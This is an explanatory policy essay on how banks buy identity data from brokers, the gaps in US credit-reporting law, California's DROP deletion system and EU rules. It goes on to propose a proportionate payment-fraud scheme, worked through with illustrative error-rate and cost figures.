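Banks can buy information about customers from data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. These brokers supply many of the identity checks that banks run on new applicants. They compile their files from credit records, public registers, shops, apps and other brokers. Criminals use some of the same data to choose victims and impersonate people.

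### What fraud teams buy

A broker's basic product is a history of one person's names, addresses and phone numbers. In the United States much of this is credit header data, the identifying details at the top of a credit report, which also include the person's Social Security number. American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* reports that many companies rely on this data to verify identities and prevent fraud. Brokers also sell device reputation, which shows whether a phone or computer has been involved in fraud at other firms, and identity scores, which estimate the chance that an applicant is an impostor or doesn't exist.

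Suppose someone applies online for a bank account in the name of Ann Lee. A typical check takes a second or two:

1. The bank sends the broker the name, date of birth, address, phone number and device code from the application.
2. The broker looks for a file in which those details appear together.
3. It looks for signs of risk, such as a phone number that first appeared last week or a Social Security number used in nine other applications this month.
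4. It returns the matches, a score and usually a few codes that explain the score.
5. The bank opens the account, asks for more evidence or refuses.

The third step works only if the broker records earlier checks, so each check adds to Ann Lee's file. The broker learns that she, or someone using her name, applied to this bank today.

The check is good at catching invented people, who have no history, but much weaker against a criminal who has a real person's details. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, 1,000 of them from impostors, and the check catches every impostor who lacks the victim's full details. If it also fails 5% of honest applicants, because they have just moved, changed their name or never borrowed money, 4,950 honest people will fail.

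| Impostors with the victim's full details | Impostors flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 70% | 300 | 4,950 | 6% |

Every large leak of personal data brings the bank closer to the situation in the second row, where it catches fewer criminals and inconveniences just as many honest people.

### How the same data helps criminals

Some brokers have knowingly sold criminals lists of likely victims. In 2021 Epsilon, a large American marketing company, agreed to pay $150 million to settle a criminal charge. Over about nine years its employees had sold data on more than 30 million people to senders of fraudulent prize and astrology letters. They used records of who had responded to earlier letters to find similar people. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused another broker, Sequoia One, of selling the payday-loan applications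 of more than 500,000 people, including their bank details. One buyer took at least $7.1 million from their accounts.

Criminals also use personal data to answer security questions, so a question about a former address is useless once the answer is for sale. In 2015 they used stolen details to pass the identity questions on a US tax agency website, which asked about things like past addresses and loans. The agency first reported about 200,000 attempts, roughly half of them successful, and later found that criminals might have accessed more than 700,000 people's records.

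Personal details make a call in a cloned voice more convincing. A people-search site may sell a woman's phone number, age and relatives' names for a few dollars, and her grandson's social media videos supply his voice. AI probably changes which broker data criminals value most. A list of gullible people saves less effort when an AI system can call everyone cheaply, but a relative's name or a recent change of address still makes each call more believable.

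Criminals who can't buy data openly have stolen it or posed as legitimate customers.

| Company | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| ChoicePoint, 2005 | Criminals opened accounts as legitimate businesses and bought files | More than 163,000 people; at least 800 cases of identity theft |
| Court Ventures, until 2012 | Hieu Minh Ngo posed as a private investigator and resold the data he obtained | $65 million in false tax refund claims, in the names of 13,673 people |
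| Equifax, 2017 | Hackers stole credit records | About 147 million people |
| National Public Data, 2024 | Hackers published background-check files | Up to 2.9 billion records, many of them duplicates |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2024 | An intruder obtained data through an outside software platform | About 364,000 people |

The scale of a breach is a poor measure of the fraud it causes. American prosecutors blamed the Equifax theft on the Chinese military, and the stolen records haven't visibly reached fraudsters. Ngo's much smaller operation led directly to false tax claims. Consumer Reports (2025) describes people who blame brokers for spam, scams and identity theft, but victims rarely know how a caller got their number. Nobody has measured what share of fraud depends on broker data.

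### The American credit-reporting law

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 after similar abuses. In one case, a reporter using the name of a fictitious company asked 20 credit bureaus for files and obtained 10 of the files. The law limits who may obtain a consumer report and for what purposes, such as lending, insurance or employment. It also requires reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate, and it lets people see their files and dispute mistakes.

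These rights apply only to "consumer reports" from "consumer reporting agencies". One brand may sell both covered and uncovered products. Redact, a privacy-software company, quotes LexisNexis as saying that one of its companies is a consumer reporting agency and that another, which sells identity verification and fraud prevention, is not. Someone refused by a bank because of the second company's data may therefore have no FCRA right to correct it. In 2023 comments, the National Consumer Law Center wrote that the three main credit bureaus also sell financial information, such as people's assets, in products that they treat as outside the act.

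Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies to a data seller can depend on the seller's stated purpose. Lindsay Kidd lost a chance at a job with a state health department after CLEAR, a search service then owned by Thomson Reuters, wrongly linked her to a theft conviction. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency, because it did not intend to supply consumer reports and barred customers from using CLEAR to make hiring decisions. Kidd therefore could not use the FCRA against the company.

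Another federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, covers financial data that the FCRA does not, including credit header data. Kraczon and Sherman (2025) argue in *Unbridled and Underregulated*, a paper for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that the Act protects people weakly. It relies on privacy notices that hardly anyone reads, and gives consumers only a right to opt out of some disclosures. That right has many exceptions, including one for fraud prevention.

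### The withdrawn rule

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to close these gaps in *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024). A broker selling someone's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would generally have become a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer wanted the data for. Credit header data would have counted as a consumer report if the company had collected it to prepare one. Another provision, which might have helped Kidd, would have made a company responsible when a buyer used its data for a purpose the FCRA covers, even if the company hadn't expected that use.

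The proposal drew 660 public comments, according to EPIC (2025). The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew it on 15 May 2025. In its withdrawal notice (CFPB, 2025), the bureau said that the proposal no longer matched its policy or its reading of the FCRA, and that commenters had questioned its legal authority.

#### Did the proposal exceed the law?

The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), whose members include the credit bureaus, argued that only Congress could make such a change. According to CDIA (2025), a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends to provide consumer reports, though a court can infer that intent from the company's conduct. CDIA compared the proposal to using a law on blue cars to regulate everything blue.

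This argument is strong against treating every sale of income data as a consumer report. It is weaker for credit header data, because the FCRA's definition also covers information *collected* for credit decisions, which is why credit bureaus collect names and addresses. The industry's best reply is that the information must also bear on someone's creditworthiness, character or way of life, and a name and address reveal little about these. No court ruled on the proposal, so the question remains open.

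#### Would it have weakened fraud detection?

CDIA also warned that the rule would disrupt anti-fraud and police work built over decades on credit header data. It pointed out that the CFPB had admitted nearly two dozen times that it lacked data on the market or the rule's effects.

But the CFPB had written that companies could still supply reports to prevent fraud or verify identity in connection with a purpose the FCRA allows, such as opening a bank account or applying for benefits. Ann Lee's application would have gone through the same check. The new limits would have mattered more for searches about people who had not started a transaction, such as a bank's search on a stranger about to receive a payment, or an investigator's search for everyone linked to an address. Brokers would also have had to handle disputes, which would have cost them money but helped honest applicants who failed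 the check.

The industry was probably right that the rule would have ended some useful searches, but any suggestion that it would have stopped ordinary identity checks was wrong. Brokers could help settle the question by publishing how much fraud credit header data prevents in each use.

#### Would it have stopped sales to scammers?

The CFPB argued in its announcement that identity thieves and scammers buy financial profiles to target older people and those in financial distress. After the agency withdrew its proposed rule on data brokers, Consumer Reports predicted in *CFPB withdraws proposed rule that would have prevented data brokers from selling* that more Social Security numbers would reach criminals.

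The Epsilon case supports the claim that the open market contributes to fraud, but the proposed rule might not have covered that sale, because Epsilon's lists drew on people's responses to mailings rather than their credit histories. The rule is much more likely to have covered the payday-loan applications in the Sequoia One case. It would have reduced the supply of financial details to criminals without ending the trade in lists of likely victims.

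CDIA suggested that the CFPB could instead take individual brokers to court, which would require a working regulator. The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers* reports that the CFPB tried to lay off about 90% of its staff a month before withdrawing the rule, but courts intervened. NCLC's *What States Can Do* (2026) proposes that states with broad credit-reporting laws adopt similar rules.

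### California's deletion system

California lets residents ask hundreds of data brokers to delete their data with one request. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August. A resident enters details such as her email address and phone number, which the system scrambles into codes. Each broker scrambles its own records with the same formula and deletes any matching data it has no legal ground to keep. It must repeat the deletion at least every 45 days, so it can't just buy her details again and keep them.

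The *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, reports that more than 550,000 people had signed up by early October. At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of them, and 100 or more had done so for 70%. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the platform had over 600,000 users by 24 November, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. Those users are roughly 2% of the state's adults, but the platform is a large change from the old system, under which people had to contact each broker separately.

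Brokers report the deletion figures themselves, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. Tobin (2026) writes for a company that sells a privacy app, but *The Fine Print* quotes the regulations accurately on the limits of a "deleted" status. A broker can report a deletion and still keep exempt data, archived copies and anything it collected directly from the person. Public records fall outside the law.

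A broker that ignores a request may face a fine of $200 per request per day, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live*. Ignoring requests from all 600,000 users for one day could therefore cost $120 million. Actual fines have been much smaller. For example, a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

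The results don't show whether DROP has reduced scams or weakened identity checks. A criminal may find fewer details about someone who has used it, but a bank may also mistake a person with no history for an invented one. Such mistakes should be limited, because brokers are allowed to keep the data they need for fraud prevention. According to Redact, the LexisNexis company that sells fraud checks granted 12,692 of the 12,769 deletion requests it received in 2024. Most requests therefore evidently didn't threaten its business, although it may have kept exempt data.

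CalPrivacy should publish how often brokers claim each exemption. A broker that refuses a deletion request must already report the legal provision it relied on, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, but Tobin notes that the status shown to the consumer doesn't name that provision.

### How European law treats the same trade

In the EU, a broker needs a legal basis for holding personal data and generally has to tell people that it holds their data. People can stop the use of their data for direct marketing by objecting, and no fraud exemption overrides that right. They can also object to the use of their data in a fraud database, but the broker may continue if it shows compelling grounds.

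Telling people that a company holds their data can lead many of them to object. In 2019 Poland's data-protection authority ordered Bisnode, which sold business data, to notify millions of people whose details it had taken from public registers. The company had emailed only about 90,000 of them, and some 12,000 of those had objected. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA could not keep information about people's discharge from bankruptcy for three years when the public register deleted it after six months.

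European regulators sometimes lose on appeal. In 2020 Britain's data-protection regulator ordered Experian to change how it used people's data for marketing, but a tribunal overturned most of the order in 2023, and a higher tribunal rejected the regulator's appeal. Fraud checks remain lawful under these rules. The main difference from the United States is that European companies must justify holding the data even if nobody has asked them to delete it.

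### Purchases by government agencies

American police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history, but agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. They argue that buying data forces nobody to hand it over and that other customers can buy the same data. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three agencies, including ICE, had bought phone-location data without following their own privacy rules.

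Law enforcement agencies also search identity data that was collected partly to stop fraud. ICE signed a contract with LexisNexis in 2021 worth up to $22.1 million, and records obtained by immigrant-rights groups showed more than 1.2 million searches in seven months. Police can justify buying an address to find a kidnapper quickly, but buying data instead of getting a warrant is much harder to justify, because it removes the judge's check without reducing the intrusion on the person.

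*Chatrie* concerned data that police had compelled Google to provide, so it does not settle whether police may buy such data. A bill to require a court order for these purchases passed the House of Representatives 219 to 199 in 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. Montana restricted purchases by its own agencies in 2025. California instead requires brokers to disclose whether they have sold data to or shared it with governments, police or AI developers in the past year. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some brokers have filed incorrect information.

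A bank can't fix this by itself, but it can use its contract to bar its broker from giving any government agency the record of the bank's checks. Otherwise the government might learn from those checks where the bank's customers have accounts.

### The fraud exemption, clause by clause

Legislators usually exempt fraud prevention from privacy laws because criminals could otherwise have the evidence against them deleted. *Data Brokers and Proportionate Regulation* (2026), by CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, stresses the difference between brokers that stop fraud and those that enable stalking. The distinction is sound, but a single broker can do both with the same file, so an exemption should depend on how the data is used.

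| Question | California's deletion law | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may claim it? | The broker, which decides for itself and reports its reason | Financial firms, and companies that receive their data |
| For what use? | Resisting deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions, where necessary and proportionate | Preventing "actual or potential" fraud, unauthorised transactions, claims or "other liability" |
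| For how long? | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Is resale allowed? | For the exempt purpose, but not for marketing | If the new buyer's purpose also falls within an exception |

California's version is stricter, but much of the data falls outside it. The state's deletion law excludes companies to the extent that either federal law covers them, so credit header data generally stays under the looser federal rules.

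The federal exemption is too broad mainly because it covers "potential" fraud. Criminals could impersonate anyone, so a broker can justify keeping a file on every adult and never has a reason to delete it. The exemption also covers "other liability", which extends it beyond fraud. Each resale moves the data further from the bank that supplied it. Ngo was able to become a customer because sellers at each stage rely largely on the buyer's own description of its purpose.

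### A narrower exemption

A legislature could replace these clauses with six rules:

1. A firm may request a check only when someone applies to it, logs in or tries to make a payment, and only on the person whose identity they are using.
2. The firm sends the details it has received. The broker replies only whether they match, with any specific fraud warning and the reason for it.
3. Both may use the data only to decide whether that application, login or payment is fraudulent.
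4. The firm deletes the reply once the time for a complaint has passed. The broker deletes its record of the check after 90 days, and an old address or number after five years.
5. Nobody may resell the data. The broker may give it to a public body only under a court order, unless that body is itself requesting a check under rule 1.
6. A firm that refuses someone because of a check must tell her which broker supplied it, and the broker must let her see and correct her data.

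Here is how the rules apply to Ann Lee's application and to a list of people over 70 who have entered prize draws.

| Rule | Identity check | Marketing list |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has started a transaction | Yes | No, the seller chose the people |
| Reply reveals no new personal details | Yes, it confirms what she entered | No, it supplies names and addresses |
| Used only to detect fraud | Yes | No |
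| Deleted on time | Yes, if the bank and broker comply | The buyer can keep it |
| No resale | Yes | The list exists to be sold |
| Person can correct it | Yes | She doesn't know about it |

The list fails even if the buyer claims to be protecting older people from scams, because nobody on it has started a transaction. The second rule also limits the harm from a fake customer like Ngo, who could confirm details he already had but not obtain new ones. Brokers would have to limit repeated attempts, because a criminal could otherwise guess the missing digits of a Social Security number one by one.

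The 90-day limit still lets a broker notice a number used in nine applications in a month. For older history, the broker could keep the year it first recorded a person and delete her former addresses. That would help a bank spot an invented customer without the broker storing the answers to security questions.

The main burden falls on investigators. A bank that suspects a mule network could no longer buy the names of everyone who has lived at an address. It could ask another bank about a particular suspect or pass the case to the police, but both would be slower. A legislature that finds this too restrictive could allow such searches for a named investigator with a documented case, and require an auditor to check a sample. It should not restore the word "potential", which would let the broker keep a file on everyone again.

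The rules can't take back data that criminals already have, so matching names and addresses will keep getting weaker as a test of identity. Signed credentials in an identity wallet could eventually replace much of this matching. Each exemption should therefore expire unless the legislature renews it on evidence that the checks still catch impostors.

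## A proportionate design, worked through with numbers

Limits on bought data work best as part of a national scheme for bank transfers. A bank that deletes every data broker's reply on time still does serious harm if it freezes accounts because of one unreliable alert. The scheme below combines the design choices from earlier sections, for a country with about as much fraud as Britain.

### The scheme step by step

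| Stage | What the bank does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | Offers passkeys, checks payees' names, and limits transfers to new payees to £1,000 a day unless the customer raises the cap a day ahead | Her settings; names that banks already hold |
| Every payment | Scores it inside the bank | Amount, whether the payee is new, a device code, the country of the IP address |
| First flag | Warns her about the likely scam and asks what the payment is for | Her answer |
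| Second check | Asks her phone network whether she is on a long incoming call, and the payee's bank whether the account is under 30 days old | Two yes-or-no replies, which the bank deletes after the decision |
| Hold | Stops that payment only, tells her why and has a member of staff review it within four hours | The evidence in this case |
| Confirmed fraud | Warns the other banks that handled the money | The account number and the finding |

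No central body receives the payments or the scores. Banks buy identity data only under the six rules for brokers.

The woman in the investment scam wants to send £2,000. The scammer, who has befriended her, persuades her to raise the cap, which delays him by a day. Her bank then flags a large payment to a new payee and warns her about faked celebrity adverts. She says she is investing. Her bank learns from the payee's bank that the account is new, so it holds the payment and an employee phones her. She may still insist on paying, but she has had three chances to reconsider, and the bank has learned very little about the rest of her life.

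The EU's agreed Payment Services Regulation would allow most of this. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the payer's bank must check a payment before sending it, and the payee's bank must check it before making the money available. The payee's bank may use only its customer's details and payment history, facts about the transaction, the payer's name and warnings from other firms. Firms must jointly assess the privacy risks before they start sharing information. They may not drop or turn away a customer solely because of another firm's warning if they have not assessed that warning themselves.

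The EU rules on sharing suit the second check less well, because they let firms exchange data only if they have "objectively justified" reasons to suspect a user of fraud. A first flag that is usually wrong is a weak reason, and a victim on a long call is not a suspect. A law for this scheme should expressly permit the two yes-or-no questions and no other data sharing.

According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, receiving banks will have to freeze any transaction they find suspicious. Regulators should also limit this rule by defining "suspicious" so that a single weak alert is not enough for a freeze.

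### Two schemes compared

Suppose customers make 100 million payments, about a week of Faster Payments in Britain, and 10,000 of them are frauds. Two schemes use the same scoring model, which flags 80% of frauds and 0.5% of genuine payments. Scheme A freezes the account at the first flag. Scheme B, the design above, warns the customer at the first flag and holds the payment only if it also fails the second check. Of the flagged payments, 75% of the frauds and 2% of the genuine ones fail that check. All these rates are illustrative.

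| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds at first flag | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Genuine payments at first flag | About 500,000 | About 500,000 |
| Frauds stopped | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrongful freezes or holds | About 500,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of freezes or holds that are correct | 1.6% | 37.5% |

Scheme B misses 2,000 frauds that Scheme A stops. The average loss per British authorised push payment (APP) case in 2025 was £2,323, so the missed frauds cost £4.6 million. Scheme B also wrongly stops about 490,000 fewer people, assuming each false alert affects a different person. Scheme A is better only if wrongly stopping someone costs that person less than about £9.50.

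If a wrongful freeze costs £1,000 and a wrongful hold costs £200, as in the earlier example, Scheme A does £500 million of harm to innocent customers and Scheme B does £2 million. The £4.6 million estimate of Scheme B's extra losses is probably too high, because it uses the loss per case. Using UK Finance's average loss of £1,110 per payment would reduce it to £2.2 million.

Scheme A would also need far more staff. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing its 508,000 freezes would take about 2,400 people a full week, compared with about 76 people for Scheme B's 16,000 holds. Without those staff, freezes on innocent customers would last longer.

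At Britain's volume of payments, Scheme B would wrongly hold about 555,000 payments a year. Its second check may also not work this well. The two British results reported earlier had three or five false alerts for each fraud, compared with fewer than two here. At five to one, Scheme B would make 30,000 wrongful holds instead of 10,000, but it would still spare 470,000 people, and the break-even cost would rise only to about £9.90.

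The second check is useful only if it adds information. If the bank ran the same data through a similar model, it could get much the same result by raising the first check's threshold.

### When acting at the first flag is better

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. It assigns the same cost to a wrongful freeze and a wrongful hold, which favours Scheme A.

| Change | Extra frauds A stops | Extra innocent people A affects | A is better if each wrongful stop costs less than |
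|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 490,000 | £9.50 |
| Every fraud is an average purchase scam (£671) | 2,000 | 490,000 | £3 |
| Second check keeps only 25% of frauds | 6,000 | 490,000 | £28 |
| Fraud is ten times as common | 20,000 | 490,000 | £95 |
| First flag raises a tenth as many false alerts | 2,000 | 49,000 | £95 |
| Every fraud is an average CEO fraud (£28,000) | 2,000 | 490,000 | £114 |
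| Fraud is ten times as common and false alerts fall to a tenth | 20,000 | 49,000 | £950 |

If a wrongful stop costs £200, Scheme A is better only in the last row. A bank might see that row's conditions among payments into week-old accounts that have already received money from several strangers.

Even there, Scheme A's advantage comes from acting quickly, not from freezing the account. If each mistaken freeze does £1,000 of harm, freezing accounts would do about £50 million of harm to prevent £46 million of extra fraud. Immediately holding only the disputed sum would prevent the same fraud and do about £10 million of harm, at £200 per mistake.

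The scheme should therefore include a fast route that skips the second check when enough of the alerts that check would discard are frauds. For an average case and a £200 hold, the threshold formula gives a level of 8%. In the main example, only 0.4% of the discarded alerts are frauds, so the check is well worth making. In the last row, 29% are, so the bank should hold those payments at once.

Banks that must refund victims may still prefer Scheme A, because their customers bear most of the harm from wrongful freezes. A regulator therefore has to make wrongful freezes cost the bank more.

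### Compensation for wrongful holds

Suppose a bank must pay £25 whenever it stops a payment for more than four hours and finds no fraud. It would owe up to £12.5 million under Scheme A and at most £250,000 under Scheme B. Scheme A prevents £4.6 million of extra fraud, so this small fixed sum is enough to make Scheme B, the less harmful scheme, cheaper for the bank. Customers with larger losses could still claim them.

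The Dutch student-finance agency DUO is an example of late compensation for fraud checks, some of which date from 2012. DUO used an algorithm to choose which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for living away from home, and a ministry report concluded that it had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities. Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* reports that about 12,000 people who had home visits will get €500 each, and 10,000 who lost grants or faced other sanctions will get €2,000 each. The compensation scheme will cost about €80 million in total.

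Working out individual amounts is slow and expensive. Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* puts the cost of repaying the fines at €47 million for the students and €14 million for administration, so administration costs about 30 cents for each euro repaid.

A bank should therefore pay the fixed sum automatically, without a claim form. Banks could then record doubtful holds as justified to avoid paying, so an auditor should check a sample. Customers could also trigger holds deliberately to collect £25, so the automatic payment should have an annual limit.

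### Error rates for each group

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already publishes some of the figures a bank should have to publish. Its model flags risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit. An official then decides each flagged case. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups over the year to March 2025.

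| Group | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 55 to 65, compared with 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| People reporting an illness, compared with others | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its flags were about equally accurate for both groups, so it must also have wrongly flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The gap was wider still for people aged 55 to 65. The department saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination but decided to retrain the model because of its results for nationality and some age groups. That was reasonable, and publishing the figures lets outsiders judge whether retraining works.

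The published tables have two gaps that a bank should avoid. They give ratios instead of rates, so readers cannot calculate how many innocent people the model flagged. They also omit ethnicity, because too few claimants answered the equality questions. An outside statistical body can fill the second gap. According to Ad Valvas, a newspaper at VU Amsterdam, Statistics Netherlands shared data on students' migration background with the foundation Algorithm Audit. The bias in DUO's checks proved somewhat worse than earlier estimates based on surnames suggested.

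Governments have been reluctant to publish such results. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier analysis of the benefits model came out through a freedom-of-information request. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, ministers had also told Parliament that they had no plans to publish details of the algorithms or the results of trials.

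Secrecy has some justification, because a fraudster inventing a claimant could learn from the department's tables to make that person a British 40-year-old with an illness. Banks could reduce this risk by publishing error rates a year late, after retraining the model, while giving the regulator current figures.

The agreed EU regulation does not require firms to report error rates. They must report frauds, refunds and refused refunds, and the EU's banking authority and central bank will publish the combined totals each year. Article 82 does not mention genuine payments that banks stopped. The combined totals also would not let anyone compare one bank with another.

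Banks should also publish the system's benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions told a parliamentary committee that its model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then rejected. It argued that its wider controls had prevented much larger losses. The direct saving is modest for a system that scores a large share of new claimants, and the public needs both figures to judge whether the system is proportionate.

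### An audit of the software itself

Publishing how a model works does not guarantee that the software works that way. Dutch probation officers use a formula called OXREC to estimate whether suspects and convicted people will reoffend. The formula was public and fairly simple, but the justice inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) found three faults in the software that had gone unnoticed since 2018. The report's simulations suggest that a correct version would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one.

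Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) explains that the software had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people. It also reports that the system was wrong 20% of the time, but this misreads the inspectors' figure, which measures how often the faults changed the result, not how often the predictions proved wrong.

Human review did not reveal the faults. The inspectors found that the probation service sometimes encouraged staff to adopt OXREC's result, and that an internal podcast had compared staff judgement without the tool to tossing a coin. A bank's auditor should therefore run test payments through the live system and compare its scores with those from the documented model.

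Problems of this kind are common. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) also found that six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

Auditors can test a model without taking personal records off-site. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how its journalists designed tests for the city to run on real welfare data. The city returned only totals. But it could not fully reproduce some of its results, and the journalists had to trust its numbers. A national auditor should run the tests itself on the bank's premises.

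The auditor also needs freedom to publish. In Britain, the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens, visited the benefits department and saw confidential data. It could report only that it was satisfied the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. A model that meets this description can still flag non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, because other facts about a claim can vary with nationality. An auditor of banks should be able to withhold exact rules but should always publish error rates and serious faults.

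### A trial with a comparison group

Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations to predict which welfare applications deserved a closer look. The city then had experts reinvestigate flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. The city reweighted the training data, which nearly removed that gap, and used the new model on real applications from June to August 2023.

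The bias then reversed. Dutch nationals were now more likely than other people to be wrongly selected, and women were 22% more likely than men. The pilot was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

The openresearch.amsterdam account reports that the pilot gave positive results on its chosen measures, and attributes the decision to stop it to the city council's concerns, which a council representing affected residents shared. Lighthouse Reports' less favourable account is more convincing because it worked from the counts of right and wrong flags for each group. Both accounts show the value of letting people outside the project stop it.

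An important flaw in Amsterdam's pilot was that the model replaced caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two. The British benefits department avoids this by also sending officials a random sample of requests, without telling them which ones the model flagged. Officials found fraud in the flagged requests 2.9 times as often as in the random sample. That may be useful for benefits, but it would be far too weak for bank payments. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a model with the same advantage over random selection would flag about 3,400 payments for each fraud it found.

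A bank trial should randomly assign customers, not payments, to avoid the weakness in Ant International's trial. One million customers would get the full scheme. Another million would get the name checks, caps and warnings, but not the second check or the holds. Comparing the two groups would apply the necessity test in practice, by showing how much more fraud the scheme prevents when it includes the more intrusive steps.

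At Britain's rate, a million adults suffer about 4,500 APP frauds a year, so a trial with two groups of that size could reliably detect a fall of about 6%. A million adults also make roughly 100 million transfers a year, which would mean 10,000 wrongful holds at the rates above. A minority making up 5% of customers would face about 500 of these holds, enough for the trial to detect an error rate a fifth higher than average.

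Because victims report investment scams so late, analysts should date each fraud to the day the victim paid and wait at least 18 months before judging the result.

### An expiry date

An expiry date forces a legislature to look at the evidence. The best-known example is Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. It lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress replaced it the next day with a law that ended the bulk collection. But leaked documents had exposed the programme two years earlier, and that publicity mattered as much as the expiry date. Congress renewed another expiring surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

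Governments can also remove an expiry date. In a January 2026 letter, Britain's Social Security Advisory Committee (SSAC, 2026) thanked officials for explaining why they were removing a sunset clause from benefits regulations. The expiry date for payment monitoring should therefore be set in an act of parliament, which ministers cannot amend by themselves.

Three years is a sensible first period because it allows for a one-year trial and 18 months for late reports. The power to ask the two questions and then hold payments would end after that unless legislators renewed it based on published results. Name checks and payment caps could continue indefinitely.

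The law should also say what replaces the power if it lapses. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that switching off an algorithm has its own risks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank did so, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Banks should therefore keep a tested set of simple rules and warnings ready.

### Is the scheme too slow for AI-run fraud?

Critics could object that this scheme's pause for questions is too slow when AI lets criminals run thousands of scams at once and move money in minutes. Speed does matter, as the Thai figures on mule accounts showed.

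But the second check happens before the money leaves the victim's bank. Software can obtain both replies in seconds, and the slower human review happens while the money is on hold. The receiving bank has another chance to stop the payment before it makes the money available. Scheme A is no faster at this point, since both schemes stop the payment before it leaves.

Many scams also involve several payments, so a bank that misses the first can still prevent some of the loss. It can make later payments easier to detect by treating a payee as new for 90 days.

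AI could also defeat the second check by coaching thousands of victims through the bank's questions, or by telling them to hang up before paying. The comparison table allows for this. If the check stopped only a quarter of the flagged frauds, Scheme B would stop 2,000 frauds instead of 6,000, but Scheme A would still be worse unless a wrongful stop cost less than £28. It would be better to improve the check with facts the criminal does not control, such as the age of the receiving account.

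The objection is strongest for account takeover, where the criminal answers the bank's questions. A large payment from a newly registered device should therefore go through the fast route, with an immediate hold until the bank reaches the customer on a number it already had.

### Will the scheme spread to other uses?

The reports that American banks file began as a tool against crime and now also support immigration enforcement, so any new monitoring would probably face pressure to expand too. A minister could ask banks to score payments for signs of tax evasion, benefit fraud or donations to a banned group. The software would already exist, so adding these checks would cost little.

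Legal limits help, but a later legislature can repeal them. Limits built into the system are harder to reverse. If each bank scores its own payments and deletes the phone network's reply after each decision, there is no national database to search and no history of calls to request. A government that wanted either would have to order new collection, publicly and at some expense.

The law should also let the bank use the scores only to stop fraud against its customers. Any other use should require a new statute with its own trial and proportionality test. Auditors should publish every purpose for which a bank has run the model. To hide a second use, a bank would then have to deceive its auditor rather than just reinterpret its own policy.

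These measures do not remove the risk. Banks keep payment records for years under other laws, and a government could order them to search those records with or without this scheme. The scheme would add an established national practice of stopping payments based on a score, which a future government could use against people it dislikes. A legislature that considers this likely should adopt the name checks, caps and warnings first, and add scored holds only if the trial shows that they prevent substantially more fraud.
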